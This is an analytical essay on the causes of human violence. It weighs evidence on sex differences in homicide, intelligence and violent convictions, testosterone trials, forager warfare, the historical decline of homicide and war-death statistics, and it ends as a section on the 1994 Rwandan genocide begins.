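In countries with many homicides, such as Brazil and Jamaica, male victims greatly outnumber female ones, but in countries with few, such as Japan and Switzerland, the sexes face a more equal risk (UNODC's *Global Study on Homicide*, 2023). This difference, which seems to contradict the theory, probably arises because killings between men outside the family vary most between countries. Where these are rare, killings at home make up more of the total, and their victims are more often women. Partners and relatives committed almost 60% of the killings of women in 2024, against 11% of the killings of men. A UN report in November 2026 estimated that 78,000 women and girls were victims of homicide in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Five women killed each hour by relatives in 2025*.

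### Did people evolve to kill?

Even if evolution made young men competitive, it may not have given anyone a motive to kill. Daly and Wilson saw most homicide as a by-product of other motives. In their account, a man may use violence to frighten his wife into staying, and occasionally go too far and kill her. They called such deaths "tragic slips", a phrase quoted in *Natural-Born Killers?* (2008), a blog post on the dispute.

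David Buss and Joshua Duntley disagree. Their homicide adaptation theory holds that killing itself often helped our ancestors, for example by removing a rival, gaining resources or getting rid of a stepchild. They argue that the mind therefore evolved several mechanisms for killing, each responding to a particular situation, and that fantasies about killing are part of these mechanisms.

The two theories agree about much of the existing evidence, including the excess of young men. They would disagree about the following.

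| Evidence | If killing is an adaptation | If killing is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal and non-lethal assaults | They differ in victims and circumstances | They differ mainly in force, weapons and luck |
| Victims who are worth more to the attacker alive | Attackers seldom kill them | They die about as often as other people attacked equally hard |
| An attacker who finds the victim still alive | He usually finishes the job | He usually stops, and may call for help |
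| Men in small societies without police | Killers leave more children than men who only fight | Killers leave no more children |

The by-product theory fits well when a husband kills the wife he was trying to keep, or when a bar fight turns lethal though neither man expected it to. A killing is much harder to explain as a mistake when a man buys a gun and tracks down a wife who left him months earlier. But premeditation doesn't prove that he has an evolved mechanism specifically for killing, because people can plan almost anything. Fantasies about killing don't prove it either, since people also fantasize about things they have no evolved mechanism for, such as winning the lottery.

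The by-product theory is the safer assumption for now because it requires fewer special mechanisms. It is also less comforting, because people could then kill out of ordinary wishes for control or respect, without any evolved desire to kill.

### Test scores and violent crime

The largest study of intelligence and violence, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012), covers 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975. It matched their scores on the army's intelligence test, taken at about 18, with their criminal records up to 2009. Its definition of violent crime included homicide, assault, robbery, threats and several other offences, but not sexual crimes.

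The test has a nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Men with a violent conviction averaged 3.8, compared with 5.2 for men without one, a difference of 0.7 standard deviations or roughly 10 IQ points. The paper's conclusion gives the difference as more than one standard deviation, which doesn't match its own figures. Men with convictions for homicide averaged 3.6, so the pattern isn't limited to minor violence. The share of men with a violent conviction also kept falling towards the top of the scale.

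*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), by Joseph Schwartz and colleagues, found much the same in Finland, where offending fell as scores on an army test rose, mostly in a straight line. The study covered more than 20,000 men, nearly every man born in Finland in 1987 (Stewart-Williams, *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*). An American study, *What is the effect of IQ on offending?*, found instead that people with low or high scores offended less than those in the middle. It used a national survey of young people, and it warns that statistical methods may not be able to separate the effects of IQ and social class. None of the three studies found that the most intelligent people offend most.

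Social class could also explain the Swedish result, if poverty both lowers scores and leads to crime. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town barely changed the result, but these are crude measures of how someone grew up. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers, who share most of their upbringing. If family background were the whole explanation, the brother with the lower score should be no more likely to have a conviction than his brother.

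Within pairs of full brothers, the one with the lower test score was more likely to have a conviction, but the link was weaker than when the brothers were treated as unrelated individuals. Frisell and colleagues measured it with a probit model, which assumes that everyone has some underlying tendency to offend and that people above a threshold get convicted. Each extra point on the test was associated with a tendency 0.10 standard deviations lower within pairs, compared with 0.19 when the brothers were treated as unrelated.

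Suppose a man with an average score has a 6.6% chance of a violent conviction, the overall rate among full brothers. The two coefficients then give these risks for men who score one standard deviation lower or higher.

| Comparison | Lower score | Average score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between unrelated men | 13.0% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| Between full brothers | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.4% |

Some of the weakening comes from errors in the test. Brothers tend to have similar scores, so chance errors, such as one brother having a bad day, account for more of the difference between them than between two strangers. Frisell and colleagues calculated that, at the test's likely reliability, errors alone would reduce the coefficient from 0.19 to between 0.14 and 0.17. The observed coefficient was 0.10, so family background must explain part of the link. On these figures, very roughly 60 to 70% of the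 link remains after accounting for family background.

The remainder is not necessarily an effect of intelligence. Full brothers share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so one brother may have inherited both a lower score and a more impulsive temperament. Genes do seem to connect the two traits across generations. A study of more than a million Swedish men found that those whose fathers had criminal records scored lower on cognitive tests, and attributed this to genes that fathers and sons share (Association for Psychological Science, *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History*).

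Intelligent offenders may also be better at avoiding conviction. Frisell and colleagues think it likely that less able offenders are easier to identify and do worse under interrogation. This effect could be large, because courts worldwide convict only about four people for every ten homicide victims, according to UNODC. Evasion would make intelligent men look less violent than they are. But it would have to be very common to hide a positive link between intelligence and violence, because in the example above, men with higher scores are less than a quarter as likely to have a conviction as men with lower scores.

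Psychopathy, a personality marked by callousness and lack of remorse, is the most likely exception. Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies in which, among people with psychopathic traits, the more intelligent committed more violent offences. The joint explanation would predict roughly this, since intelligence should help a person who already wants to exploit others. But Frisell and colleagues doubt that such people affect the overall pattern much, and studies of clinical patients may not apply to intelligent psychopaths who have never come to a clinician's attention.

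### Intelligence and cooperation

If intelligence does reduce violence, it might do so partly by helping people foresee how a conflict will harm them later. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this idea in a nonviolent setting, in experiments with 792 people, mostly students. In the main sessions, they gave everyone a reasoning test, then split them into higher- and lower-scoring groups without telling them why.

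Each person played a prisoner's dilemma for money with an anonymous partner from the same group. In each round, each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12. After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another.

At first, the groups with higher and lower scores cooperated about equally often. With experience, cooperation rose to 80 to 90% in the groups with higher scores but stayed at about 40% in the groups with lower scores. People in both were equally likely to say they cooperated because it was right or felt nice, so kindness probably doesn't explain the difference. The groups with lower scores more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but usually ended the cooperation. The groups with higher scores were at least as ready to punish a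 partner who defected.

When Proto and colleagues ran the game with only a 50% chance of another round, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, except in one session. The payoffs in the table may explain why. The table compares a player who always defects with one who cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. It gives each player's average total against each type of partner.

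| Chance of another round | Strategy | Partner who cooperates until betrayed | Partner who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 |
| 75% | Always defect | 125 | 100 |
| 50% | Cooperate until betrayed | 96 | 37 |
| 50% | Always defect | 75 | 50 |

In the longer game, cooperating gains 67 points with a good partner and loses 13 with a bad one, so it is worth trying if at least one partner in six is good. In the shorter game, it gains only 21 and still loses 13, so nearly two in five partners have to be good. Intelligent players cooperated when it was likely to gain them points and mostly didn't otherwise. Proto and colleagues conclude that they are "not unconditional cooperators".

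In a follow-up experiment, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because people with higher scores trusted partners with lower scores less. In another game, players did best by agreeing on one of two outcomes, but each preferred a different one. When the difference in payoffs was small, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

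These results are some of the best evidence for how intelligence restrains people. It seems to do so through self-interest, so the restraint lasts only while the other side can retaliate or has something to offer. However, playing a game for a few pounds is very different from violence, and nobody in the experiment could hurt anyone.

### Testosterone

Zador and LeCun claimed that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Men's natural testosterone levels are a poor test of this claim, because winning or losing a contest can change them. *An Evolutionary Psychological Perspective on the Modulation of Competitive Confrontation and Risk-Taking* describes testosterone and social experience as influencing each other. Experiments that give some men testosterone and others a placebo avoid this problem.

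*Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* combines the results of trials that gave men testosterone or related steroids. It covers 12 trials with 562 men, according to *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly*. Across the trials, men who received the hormones reported more aggression, but many individual trials found no effect. In one, weekly injections of 200 milligrams did not make 31 men more irritable or readier to fight. In another, a single dose of testosterone gel had no overall effect on 114 men, although the effect depended on their self-control.

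Very large doses of testosterone may increase aggression. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes a trial in which 600 milligrams a week for six weeks made men significantly more aggressive. But men with abnormally low testosterone became less angry when doctors gave them 200 milligrams a week. In *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game*, people who received testosterone reported less aggression than those on placebo.

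Testosterone may work mainly by making men respond more strongly to a challenge. Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018), in *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, gave 103 men either testosterone or a placebo before a competition in which an opponent provoked them. They note that other experiments on humans also point to a stronger desire for status. A stronger desire for status would fit Zador and LeCun's claim better than a general increase in aggression would, because their claim is about dominance, and a man can seek status without hurting anyone.

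Still, the evidence doesn't support Zador and LeCun's comparison of testosterone with intelligence. These trials didn't measure which matters more, and the effects of ordinary doses are small and inconsistent. Short trials on adults also can't rule out larger effects earlier in life, when testosterone gives boys bigger bodies at puberty and may influence how their brains develop. The link between intelligence and violent convictions is quite large, with more intelligent people convicted less often. Zador and LeCun could fairly have said that high intelligence doesn't make people violent and left out testosterone.

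### People who order killings

The evidence so far counts offenders, so it does not show who causes the most deaths. A leader who orders a massacre appears in a criminal register as one violent man at most, and usually does not appear at all because no court convicts him.

Suppose 1,000 murderers with an average IQ of 90 kill one person each, and one leader with an IQ of 130 gives orders that kill 9,000. The average IQ of the killers is about 90, but if we count each killer once for every victim, it is 126. Studies like the Swedish one measure the first average, which ignores how many people each killer killed. In most years the first average is more useful, since homicide killed about 440,000 people a year from 2019 to 2021 and armed conflict about 94,000. In the worst years of the twentieth century, the first average would have been badly misleading.

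The best-known test scores for people who led such killing come from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Before the trial, American staff gave 21 of the defendants a German version of the Wechsler-Bellevue intelligence test. According to The Vintage News (2016), their average was 128, and only about 2% of people score that high. History Room (2021) lists the individual scores, some of which are below.

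| Defendant | Role | IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Hjalmar Schacht | Head of the central bank and economics minister | 143 |
| Arthur Seyss-Inquart | Ruler of the occupied Netherlands | 141 |
| Hermann Göring | Head of the air force | 138 |
| Albert Speer | Armaments minister | 128 |
| Ernst Kaltenbrunner | Head of the SS security apparatus | 113 |
| Julius Streicher | Publisher of an antisemitic newspaper | 106 |

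Admiral Karl Dönitz also scored 138, according to Famous Trials. In September 1942 he had forbidden German submarine crews to rescue survivors from the ships they sank, telling them to "be hard". He could give this order without losing his temper or being near the people left to drown.

The exact scores may be inaccurate. Douglas Kelley, the psychiatrist who examined the prisoners, needed a translator to give his tests, and his colleague Gustave Gilbert had little experience of diagnostic testing (The Paris Review). Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels died before they could be tested. But only an enormous error could turn a low average into 128, so the scores do show that high intelligence doesn't prevent people from taking part in atrocities.

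The Nuremberg defendants' IQ scores don't show that intelligence caused the atrocities. These men had run ministries, armies and a central bank, and people with such jobs probably score well above average under any government. Without scores for ministers in other countries, we can't tell whether the Nazi leaders' scores were unusual. The higher scorers also didn't clearly do more harm. The tribunal acquitted Schacht, who had the highest score, and sentenced Kaltenbrunner and Streicher, who had the two lowest, to hang.

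Intelligence more likely matters because it helps people reach positions where their orders can kill thousands. A violent man of low ability may end up in prison after one assault, while an able man with the same contempt for human life can finish law school, impress his superiors and run a department. The joint explanation predicts this, and the defendants' scores fit it, but a proper test would also require scores from people who competed for the same posts and failed, and from officials who reached those posts and refused to give such orders. Carrying out the orders also took many other people, most of whom had neither high office nor a history of violence.

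## Violence in human history: homicide, war and the growth of knowledge

A child born in England in 1300 had much the same brain and inherited temperament as one born there today, but grew up under a far weaker government and among people who knew far less. History therefore lets us test the explanations in a way that comparing individuals can't. Violence should have stayed roughly constant if an inherited drive alone set its level, and risen if knowledge made people more violent. A serious flaw in this test is that knowledge, wealth, courts and police all grew over the same centuries, so we can't easily attribute a change in violence to any one of them.

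### The oldest known killing

The earliest good evidence that one human killed another is about 430,000 years old. It comes from Sima de los Huesos in northern Spain, a pit at the bottom of a 13-metre shaft that held the remains of at least 28 early relatives of the Neanderthals. In *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene*, Sala, Arsuaga and colleagues (2015) examined a young adult's skull with two holes in the forehead. The edges of the holes are smooth and slanted, as they are when fresh bone breaks, and show no healing.

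The two holes are almost identical in size and outline, including a small notch in the same place, so the same object probably made both. They face different directions, which implies two separate blows. A fall down the shaft is a poor explanation, since the head would have had to hit the same stone twice. The wounds are left of centre, where a right-handed attacker facing the victim would tend to strike. Either blow alone would probably have been fatal, and Sala and colleagues infer from the second blow that the attacker meant to kill.

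Killing is thus older than our species and required only a hard object. But one skull can't show how common killing was or whether groups fought each other.

### War among foragers

Researchers have argued for decades about whether hunter-gatherers fought wars. Two papers published four years apart in Science seem to give opposite answers.

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), the economist Samuel Bowles collected estimates of the share of deaths caused by war in 15 archaeological samples and eight groups described by ethnographers or historians. The average was 14%, but the estimates vary widely, as this selection shows.

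| Burial site or people | Share of adult deaths due to war |
|---|---|
| Cemetery in Nubia, 14,000 to 12,000 years ago | 46% |
| Second cemetery nearby, same period | 3% |
| Vasiliv'ka, Ukraine, 11,000 years ago | 21% |
| Gobero, Niger, 16,000 to 8,200 years ago | 0% |
| Ache, Paraguay, before contact with outsiders | 30% |
| Tiwi, Australia, 1893–1903 | 10% |
| Agta, Philippines, 1936–1950 | 5% |

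In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) looked up every killing in the best early descriptions of 21 nomadic forager societies, taken from a standard anthropological sample. They found 148 lethal events. In 55% of the events with clear information, one person killed one other. Typical motives were rivalry over a woman, revenge on a particular killer, insults and theft. Three societies had no lethal events on record, and about half had none with more than one killer. Only 50 events, about a third, arose from disputes between groups, and 38 of those were among the Tiwi. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most killings among nomadic foragers were homicides rather than acts of war.

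The two results conflict much less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose 100 adults die in a foraging society, 15 of them by violence, and other groups kill five of those 15. Two-thirds of the killings are then internal homicides, much as Fry and Söderberg found, but 5% of all the deaths come from conflict between groups, the same share as among the Agta. The choice of measure matters so much that the Tiwi are the violent exception in one study and below average in the other.

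The definitions of war also differ. Bowles counts any event in which several members of one group set out to harm a member of another, whatever the reason. Fry and Söderberg treat personal revenge and family feuds as separate from war. Bowles argues in his reply, *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), that for evolution it matters only that people cooperated to kill an outsider, not why. That is reasonable for his purpose, but a study of motives needs to include the reasons for the killing.

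Bowles also objected that the nomadic sample leaves out settled foragers, who lived on rich coasts and rivers and could be extremely violent. He added that all 21 societies lived under the formal authority of a state that was trying to suppress fighting. Both choices probably make foragers look more peaceful than they were. His own sample may make them look more violent than they were, since cemeteries full of wounded skeletons attract attention. His 14% estimate is also far above the 2% or so that Gómez and colleagues found for prehistoric bands and tribes. *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux*, a later paper based on the same 21 societies, lists high war mortality in the distant past as one of the myths.

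The anthropologist Luke Glowacki reviewed the dispute in *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) and concluded that small-scale war is older than farming, but that cooperation between groups is also part of our evolutionary past. This seems right. But the variation in the estimates matters more than their average for judging the role of intelligence. The two Nubian cemeteries are near each other and of similar age, yet one has about 15 times the share of violent deaths, and differences in intelligence are very unlikely to explain that gap.

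### War and altruism

Bowles wanted to know the death rate in order to test an idea of Darwin's, that war favoured groups whose members would take risks for one another. In his model, an altruist has fewer children than other people but makes the group more likely to win a fight, and the winners take over the losers' place. In a large group, altruism spreads roughly when

*c* < 2*ka* × *F*/(1 − *F*)

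Here *c* is the fraction of the usual number of offspring that an altruist loses by being altruistic, and *k* is the chance that a group fights for survival in a given generation. *a* measures how much altruists improve their group's odds of winning, and *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. If *k* is 0.3, *a* is 1 and *F* is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.053, or about 0.03, so altruism can spread even if altruists have 3% fewer offspring.

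If Bowles is right, the motives that war favoured include concern for other people. A man who joins a raid to protect his friends may feel little hatred for the enemy. The model shows only that this kind of selection could have happened, but it is a reason to look beyond hostile drives for the causes of war.

### How peace between groups became possible

In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2024) treats peace as harder to explain than war. He points out that in societies without central leaders, a few young men can start a war without anyone's permission. They choose an easy target, run little risk and come home with status or loot. Their whole community then faces revenge, because the victims' relatives will often retaliate against any member of the attackers' group.

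Suppose a raid is worth 5 points to a young man, but the 100 people in his community, including him, each lose an average of 0.2 points to the revenge it provokes. He gains 4.8 points overall, while the community loses 15. If the elders can impose a fine worth 6 points, raiding leaves him worse off, even though he wants status just as much as before.

Glowacki argues that lasting peace requires people who can tolerate strangers and gain something from them, such as trade or access to water. It also requires rules against attacking outsiders, punishment for people who break them, and a way to settle a dispute before it spreads. Respected leaders and neutral mediators help a great deal. Glowacki thinks groups were cooperating by at least 300,000 years ago, but that these conditions for peace came together only within the last 100,000 years. The dates are uncertain because rules and mediators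 leave few traces.

This kind of peace is fragile. In August 2011, two herding peoples in southwest Ethiopia, the Hamar and the Daasanach, held meetings where they buried weapons and promised to punish anyone who broke the peace. On 17 September, a Daasanach man shot a Hamar man at a watering hole the two groups were sharing. A week later, five Hamar youths killed a young Daasanach herder in revenge.

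States have often ended such cycles, sometimes violently. Glowacki cites the Gebusi of New Guinea, who went from intense killing between communities to a homicide rate of zero. *Myths about hunter-gatherers redux* disputes that contact with states always has this effect, and Glowacki notes that violence sometimes rose at first. Still, where killing stopped within a generation, a change in inherited temperament can't explain it.

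A lack of violence also does not prove a lack of hostility. The Semai of Malaysia are a standard example of a peaceful people, but stronger neighbours surround them. One Semai man told an anthropologist that if his people had weapons, they would drive the Malays off their land.

Glowacki also finds it ironic that the rules, punishments and leaders that can hold young men back from a raid can send thousands of them to war.

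### Homicide in Europe since the Middle Ages

The best evidence for a long decline in violence concerns homicide. In *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (2003), the criminologist Manuel Eisner combined dozens of local studies, many based on coroners' and court records, with modern national statistics. The table gives approximate yearly killings per 100,000 people.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
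|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56 |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73 |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
| Late 20th century | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | under 2 |

Homicide rates began to fall earlier in north-western Europe than in Italy, where they were still high in the nineteenth century. In much of western Europe, rates rose again between the 1960s and the early 1990s, though they stayed far below medieval levels.

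The medieval homicide rates could be wrong, partly because historians usually know the number of killings better than the number of inhabitants. Ten killings a year make a rate of 50 per 100,000 in a town of 20,000 people, but only 33 if the town had 30,000. Many studies also cover one town for a few years, and that town may have been unusual. Oxford in the 1340s, with its armed and quarrelsome students, had a rate above 100. But some killings never reached a court, which would make the true rates higher.

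Improvements in medicine also complicate the comparison, because many people who died of a stab wound in 1350 would survive it today. But if modern surgeons could have saved half the medieval English victims, the rate would still have been more than 11 per 100,000, over ten times the modern one. Most of the English decline also came before 1800, when doctors could do little for a deep wound. These errors are large enough to make a comparison between two medieval towns unreliable, but too small to explain a twentyfold fall that appears in one region after another.

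Men committed most of the killings in every period, and much of the decline came from fewer fights between men. As in the comparison of Detroit with England and Wales, an inherited readiness to fight over status could explain why most killers were men, but not how high the homicide rate was. To explain the decline, Eisner and others point to stronger states, whose courts offered an alternative to revenge, and to upbringing and social expectations that put more weight on self-control. It is hard to tell from the records how much each of these contributed.

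### Pinker's case for decline

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this decline is part of a long-term fall in nearly every kind of violence, including war, homicide, torture, slavery and cruelty to children. He estimates, partly from Bowles's figures, that violence caused about 15% of deaths in societies without a state. His estimate for the twentieth century is about 3%, including deaths from both world wars, genocides and man-made famines.

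People still have motives for violence, such as revenge and the desire to dominate, but they also have self-control, empathy, a moral sense and reason. Pinker thinks changing circumstances strengthened these last four, though he doesn't claim that human nature improved. Governments took over punishing wrongdoers, trade made other people more valuable alive than dead, women gained influence, and people learned about lives unlike their own through reading and travel.

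The last force on Pinker's list is better reasoning, which bears directly on the intelligence explanation. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Pinker suggests that people used to abstract reasoning more easily see their own interests as no more special than anyone else's, and treat violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win.

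Better reasoning may have helped reduce violence, but it is one of the weaker parts of Pinker's case. The Swedish and Finnish conscripts with higher test scores did have fewer convictions, which makes the idea plausible, but the timing fits poorly. English homicide had fallen from 23 to about 1 per 100,000 people a year before anyone took an IQ test, and when it rose again after 1960, scores were rising too. Both world wars also happened while scores were rising. Pinker can answer that reasoning reduced violence earlier and in other ways, for example when Enlightenment writers such as Cesare Beccaria argued against torture and cruel punishment. That may be true, but then test scores are no longer evidence for it.

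Pinker's estimates for societies without a state are also open to dispute because of the problems with the samples behind them. If the figure of 2% for prehistoric bands is closer to the truth, early humans were no more violent than people in the twentieth century, and the long decline he describes began from a later peak.

### Can the record of wars show a trend?

The claim about war has drawn the most criticism. Europe's homicide figures are based on many thousands of separate killings, while a few very large wars account for most war deaths.

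*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examines 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts with at least a million deaths came on average every 34 years, and those with at least ten million every 133 years, so raising the threshold tenfold made them only about four times rarer. When deaths follow this pattern, most come from the rarest events, and an average over a few decades can be badly misleading. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average toll of large conflicts, adjusted for population, is about twice the average in the historical data.

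One analysis found that conflicts with at least five million deaths came every 93 years on average, and that there had been none for sixty years. It also found that large wars over the last 500 years seem to occur at random at a constant rate, so a long peace doesn't make the next war any more or less likely. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance of *t* years without such a war is then *e*^(−*t*/*m*). With *m* at 93 and *t* at 60, the chance is 52%, so a sixty-year gap is unsurprising. The gap would have to last about 280 years before its probability fell below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

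In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion about wars between states, using data since 1823. He calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Cirillo wrote in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of prediction methods, that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically".

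The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the claim differently in *Only the Dead* (2019). More countries and better transport create more opportunities for conflict, so he measured how often states used force relative to the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight. He found no steady decline over two centuries; the rate tended to rise until the end of the Cold War and then dropped sharply. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow very deadly. Braumoeller thought that peaceful periods depended on particular international arrangements, such as the agreements among European powers after Napoleon, which can break down.

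Pinker had already answered an early version of Taleb's criticism in *Fooled by Belligerence* (2012). He said that in his book he describes what has happened without promising anything about the future, discusses the statistics of rare, huge wars at length, and warns that another could come. He also stressed that war between great powers is only one part of the evidence.

Pinker is right that wars killed a smaller share of people in the decades after 1945 than in the decades before. His critics are right that this is weak evidence about whether the risk of a huge war has fallen. But some of them overstate their results too. Cirillo and Taleb say in one place that their descriptive results are enough to refute the claim that the world has become more peaceful, and in another that the data are neither for nor against a change. The second statement is correct, because if it takes 280 years to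 detect a fall in risk, we could not yet detect a real fall that happened in 1945.

Recent figures don't settle the matter. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded about 160,000 deaths from organized violence worldwide in 2024. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, that is 2 deaths per 100,000 people, less than half the world homicide rate of 5.1. But the program also counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since 1946. Its death count includes only people killed directly by violence, not those who die later of hunger or disease. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) similarly notes that researchers use battle deaths because those figures are more reliable, although they understate the harm to civilians.

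### More deaths but a lower death rate

Much of the argument about the decline of violence depends on whether we use total deaths or deaths as a share of population. The table gives both figures for four conflicts, using Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates of deaths and their figures for world population.

| Conflict | Deaths | Share of world population | Deaths per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
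| Three Kingdoms, China, 220–280 | 38 million | 19% | 313 |
| An Lushan rebellion, China, 755–763 | 13 million | 5.4% | 676 |
| First World War | 15 million | 0.9% | 217 |
| Second World War | 73 million | 3.2% | 527 |

The Second World War killed the most people, but it ranks third by share of population killed, and second after adjusting for how long each conflict lasted. The older figures are very uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion range from 8 million to 36 million deaths, partly because the census total may have fallen when officials stopped counting people who were still alive.

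Pinker prefers to measure war deaths as a share of population because the share reflects the risk to an individual. Cirillo and Taleb quote the psychologist Robert Epstein's objection that by this logic, two million war deaths in a year would be acceptable once the world has nine billion people. The share is more useful for judging how dangerous a century was to live in, and the total for judging how much harm humans can do.

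A third group of researchers argues that falling rates follow largely from growing populations. *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties* (Oka, Kissel and colleagues, 2017) compared societies ranging from small tribes to modern states. Kissel notes in *War, what is it good for?* that up to 40% of a hunter-gatherer group may take part in fighting, but a country of 100 million couldn't feed, equip and command an army of 40 million. Across the 295 cases, the number of fighters grew roughly in proportion to *P*^0.86, where *P* is the population. An exponent below 1 means that larger societies field more fighters in total but a smaller share of their people.

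Oka and colleagues fitted a similar equation, *G* = 0.29 × *P*^0.82, to total deaths for countries in the two world wars. It gives the following results for two imaginary countries.

| Population | Deaths predicted by the equation | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 24,000 | 2.4% |
| 100 million | 1,050,000 | 1.1% |

The larger country loses 44 times as many people, but each of its citizens is less than half as likely to die. This pattern can arise even if the two countries don't differ in motives, intelligence or institutions.

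Deaths also rose faster than the number of fighters. Across 430 conflicts, a tenfold increase in fighters was associated with about 15 times as many deaths. Oka and colleagues had expected the opposite, because large armies include many cooks, drivers and clerks. They think the main reason is probably that civilians die when a modern society's food supply and health services collapse, or when an army sets out to exterminate them. They think better weapons may also contribute.

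Falk and Hildebolt (2017) reached similar conclusions in *Annual War Deaths in Small-Scale versus State Societies Scale with Population Size*, which compared countries that fought in the world wars with 11 chimpanzee communities and 24 stateless societies. Pinker replied in Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* that life was still "far more dangerous" for the average person without a state. This is a fair answer if his figures for such societies are right, because the lower risk in large societies is real even if a formula predicts it from population size.

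Population may also explain less than Oka and colleagues claim. When they analyzed small societies and states separately, the exponent for the number of fighters was 0.96 in both, close enough to 1 that the share of people who fight may not fall with population at all. Most of the overall decline seems to come from states fielding a smaller share of their people than small societies do, which could be an effect of having a state as much as of having a large population. The comparison is also uneven because the data on small societies came from times of conflict, while many of the states were at peace. When Oka and colleagues compared the small societies only with states that were at war or had conscription, the difference was no longer significant. The exponent for deaths in the world wars is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 1.03.

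### Weapons and the worst possible war

The damage a huge war could do has grown, even if no one can show that the risk of one has changed. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could spread to Gaul but couldn't affect anyone in Australia. With today's weapons and connections between countries, a war could in principle kill everyone.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested one with the force of about 50 million tons, more than 3,000 times as much. The increase came from greater knowledge of physics and engineering and the industry to use it. People's anger and ambition didn't grow nearly that much in those 16 years, and their brains didn't change. No single person had to be clever enough to invent the whole weapon, because each generation of scientists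 started from what earlier ones had written down.

The same knowledge may have made leaders more cautious. A government that launches a nuclear attack on another nuclear power can expect to lose its own cities, and no two nuclear powers have fought a full-scale war. Like the cooperation in Proto and colleagues' experiments, this restraint depends on the other side's ability to retaliate. It also depends on nobody misreading a warning or deciding to accept the losses.

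A lower risk of war doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths on average. Suppose the yearly chance of a major war falls from 2% to 0.5%, while the death toll of such a war rises from 50 million to a billion. Expected deaths per year then rise from 1 million to 5 million. Yet people living under the second set of odds would see no major war in most decades, and might reasonably think they were safer.

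This pattern fits the joint explanation, which predicted that the rate of violence may fall while the worst possible event becomes more destructive. That prediction is fairly easy to satisfy, because it also allows the rate to rise. The other explanations made narrower predictions, which fit the evidence less well. A fixed drive alone can't explain why homicide fell twentyfold in England or stopped among the Gebusi. The simple intelligence explanation is right that knowledge increases the damage people can do, but it can't explain why Europeans killed one another less as they learned more.

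The joint explanation also leaves out institutions, which seem to have had a large effect on how violent societies were. Young men with the same desire for status may raid their neighbours in a society that honours raiders, but take their rivals to court in one that hangs killers. Institutions can also enable a few ambitious leaders to cause the deaths of millions of people, most of whom neither hated nor threatened them. Motive and capacity would therefore be a poor guide to how violent a society will be unless we also know what it rewards, what it punishes and who gives the orders.

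## Why people joined the killing in Rwanda in 1994

In Rwanda in 1994, the people giving the orders wanted ordinary civilians to help kill their neighbours, and hundreds of thousands did. Researchers have since asked many of them why they joined. The killers' answers help separate motives that depend on human feelings from motives that any calculating agent might have.

### The genocide

Most Rwandans were Hutu, and about 10% were Tutsi, the minority that had historically ruled the country. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army drawn from Tutsi refugee families, invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a peace agreement in August 1993, but on 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Within days Hutu extremists took over the government and began a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi.

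By the time the RPF won the war in July, at least 500,000 Tutsi were dead, about 75% of those in the country according to *From neighbors to killers* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2006). *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) reports that courts later prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for less organized violence. Attackers usually came in large groups, averaging 116 people by one estimate, so they had the kind of advantage in numbers that lets chimpanzees kill at little risk to themselves. *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* (McDoom, 2020) estimates that one in five Hutu men committed an act of violence.

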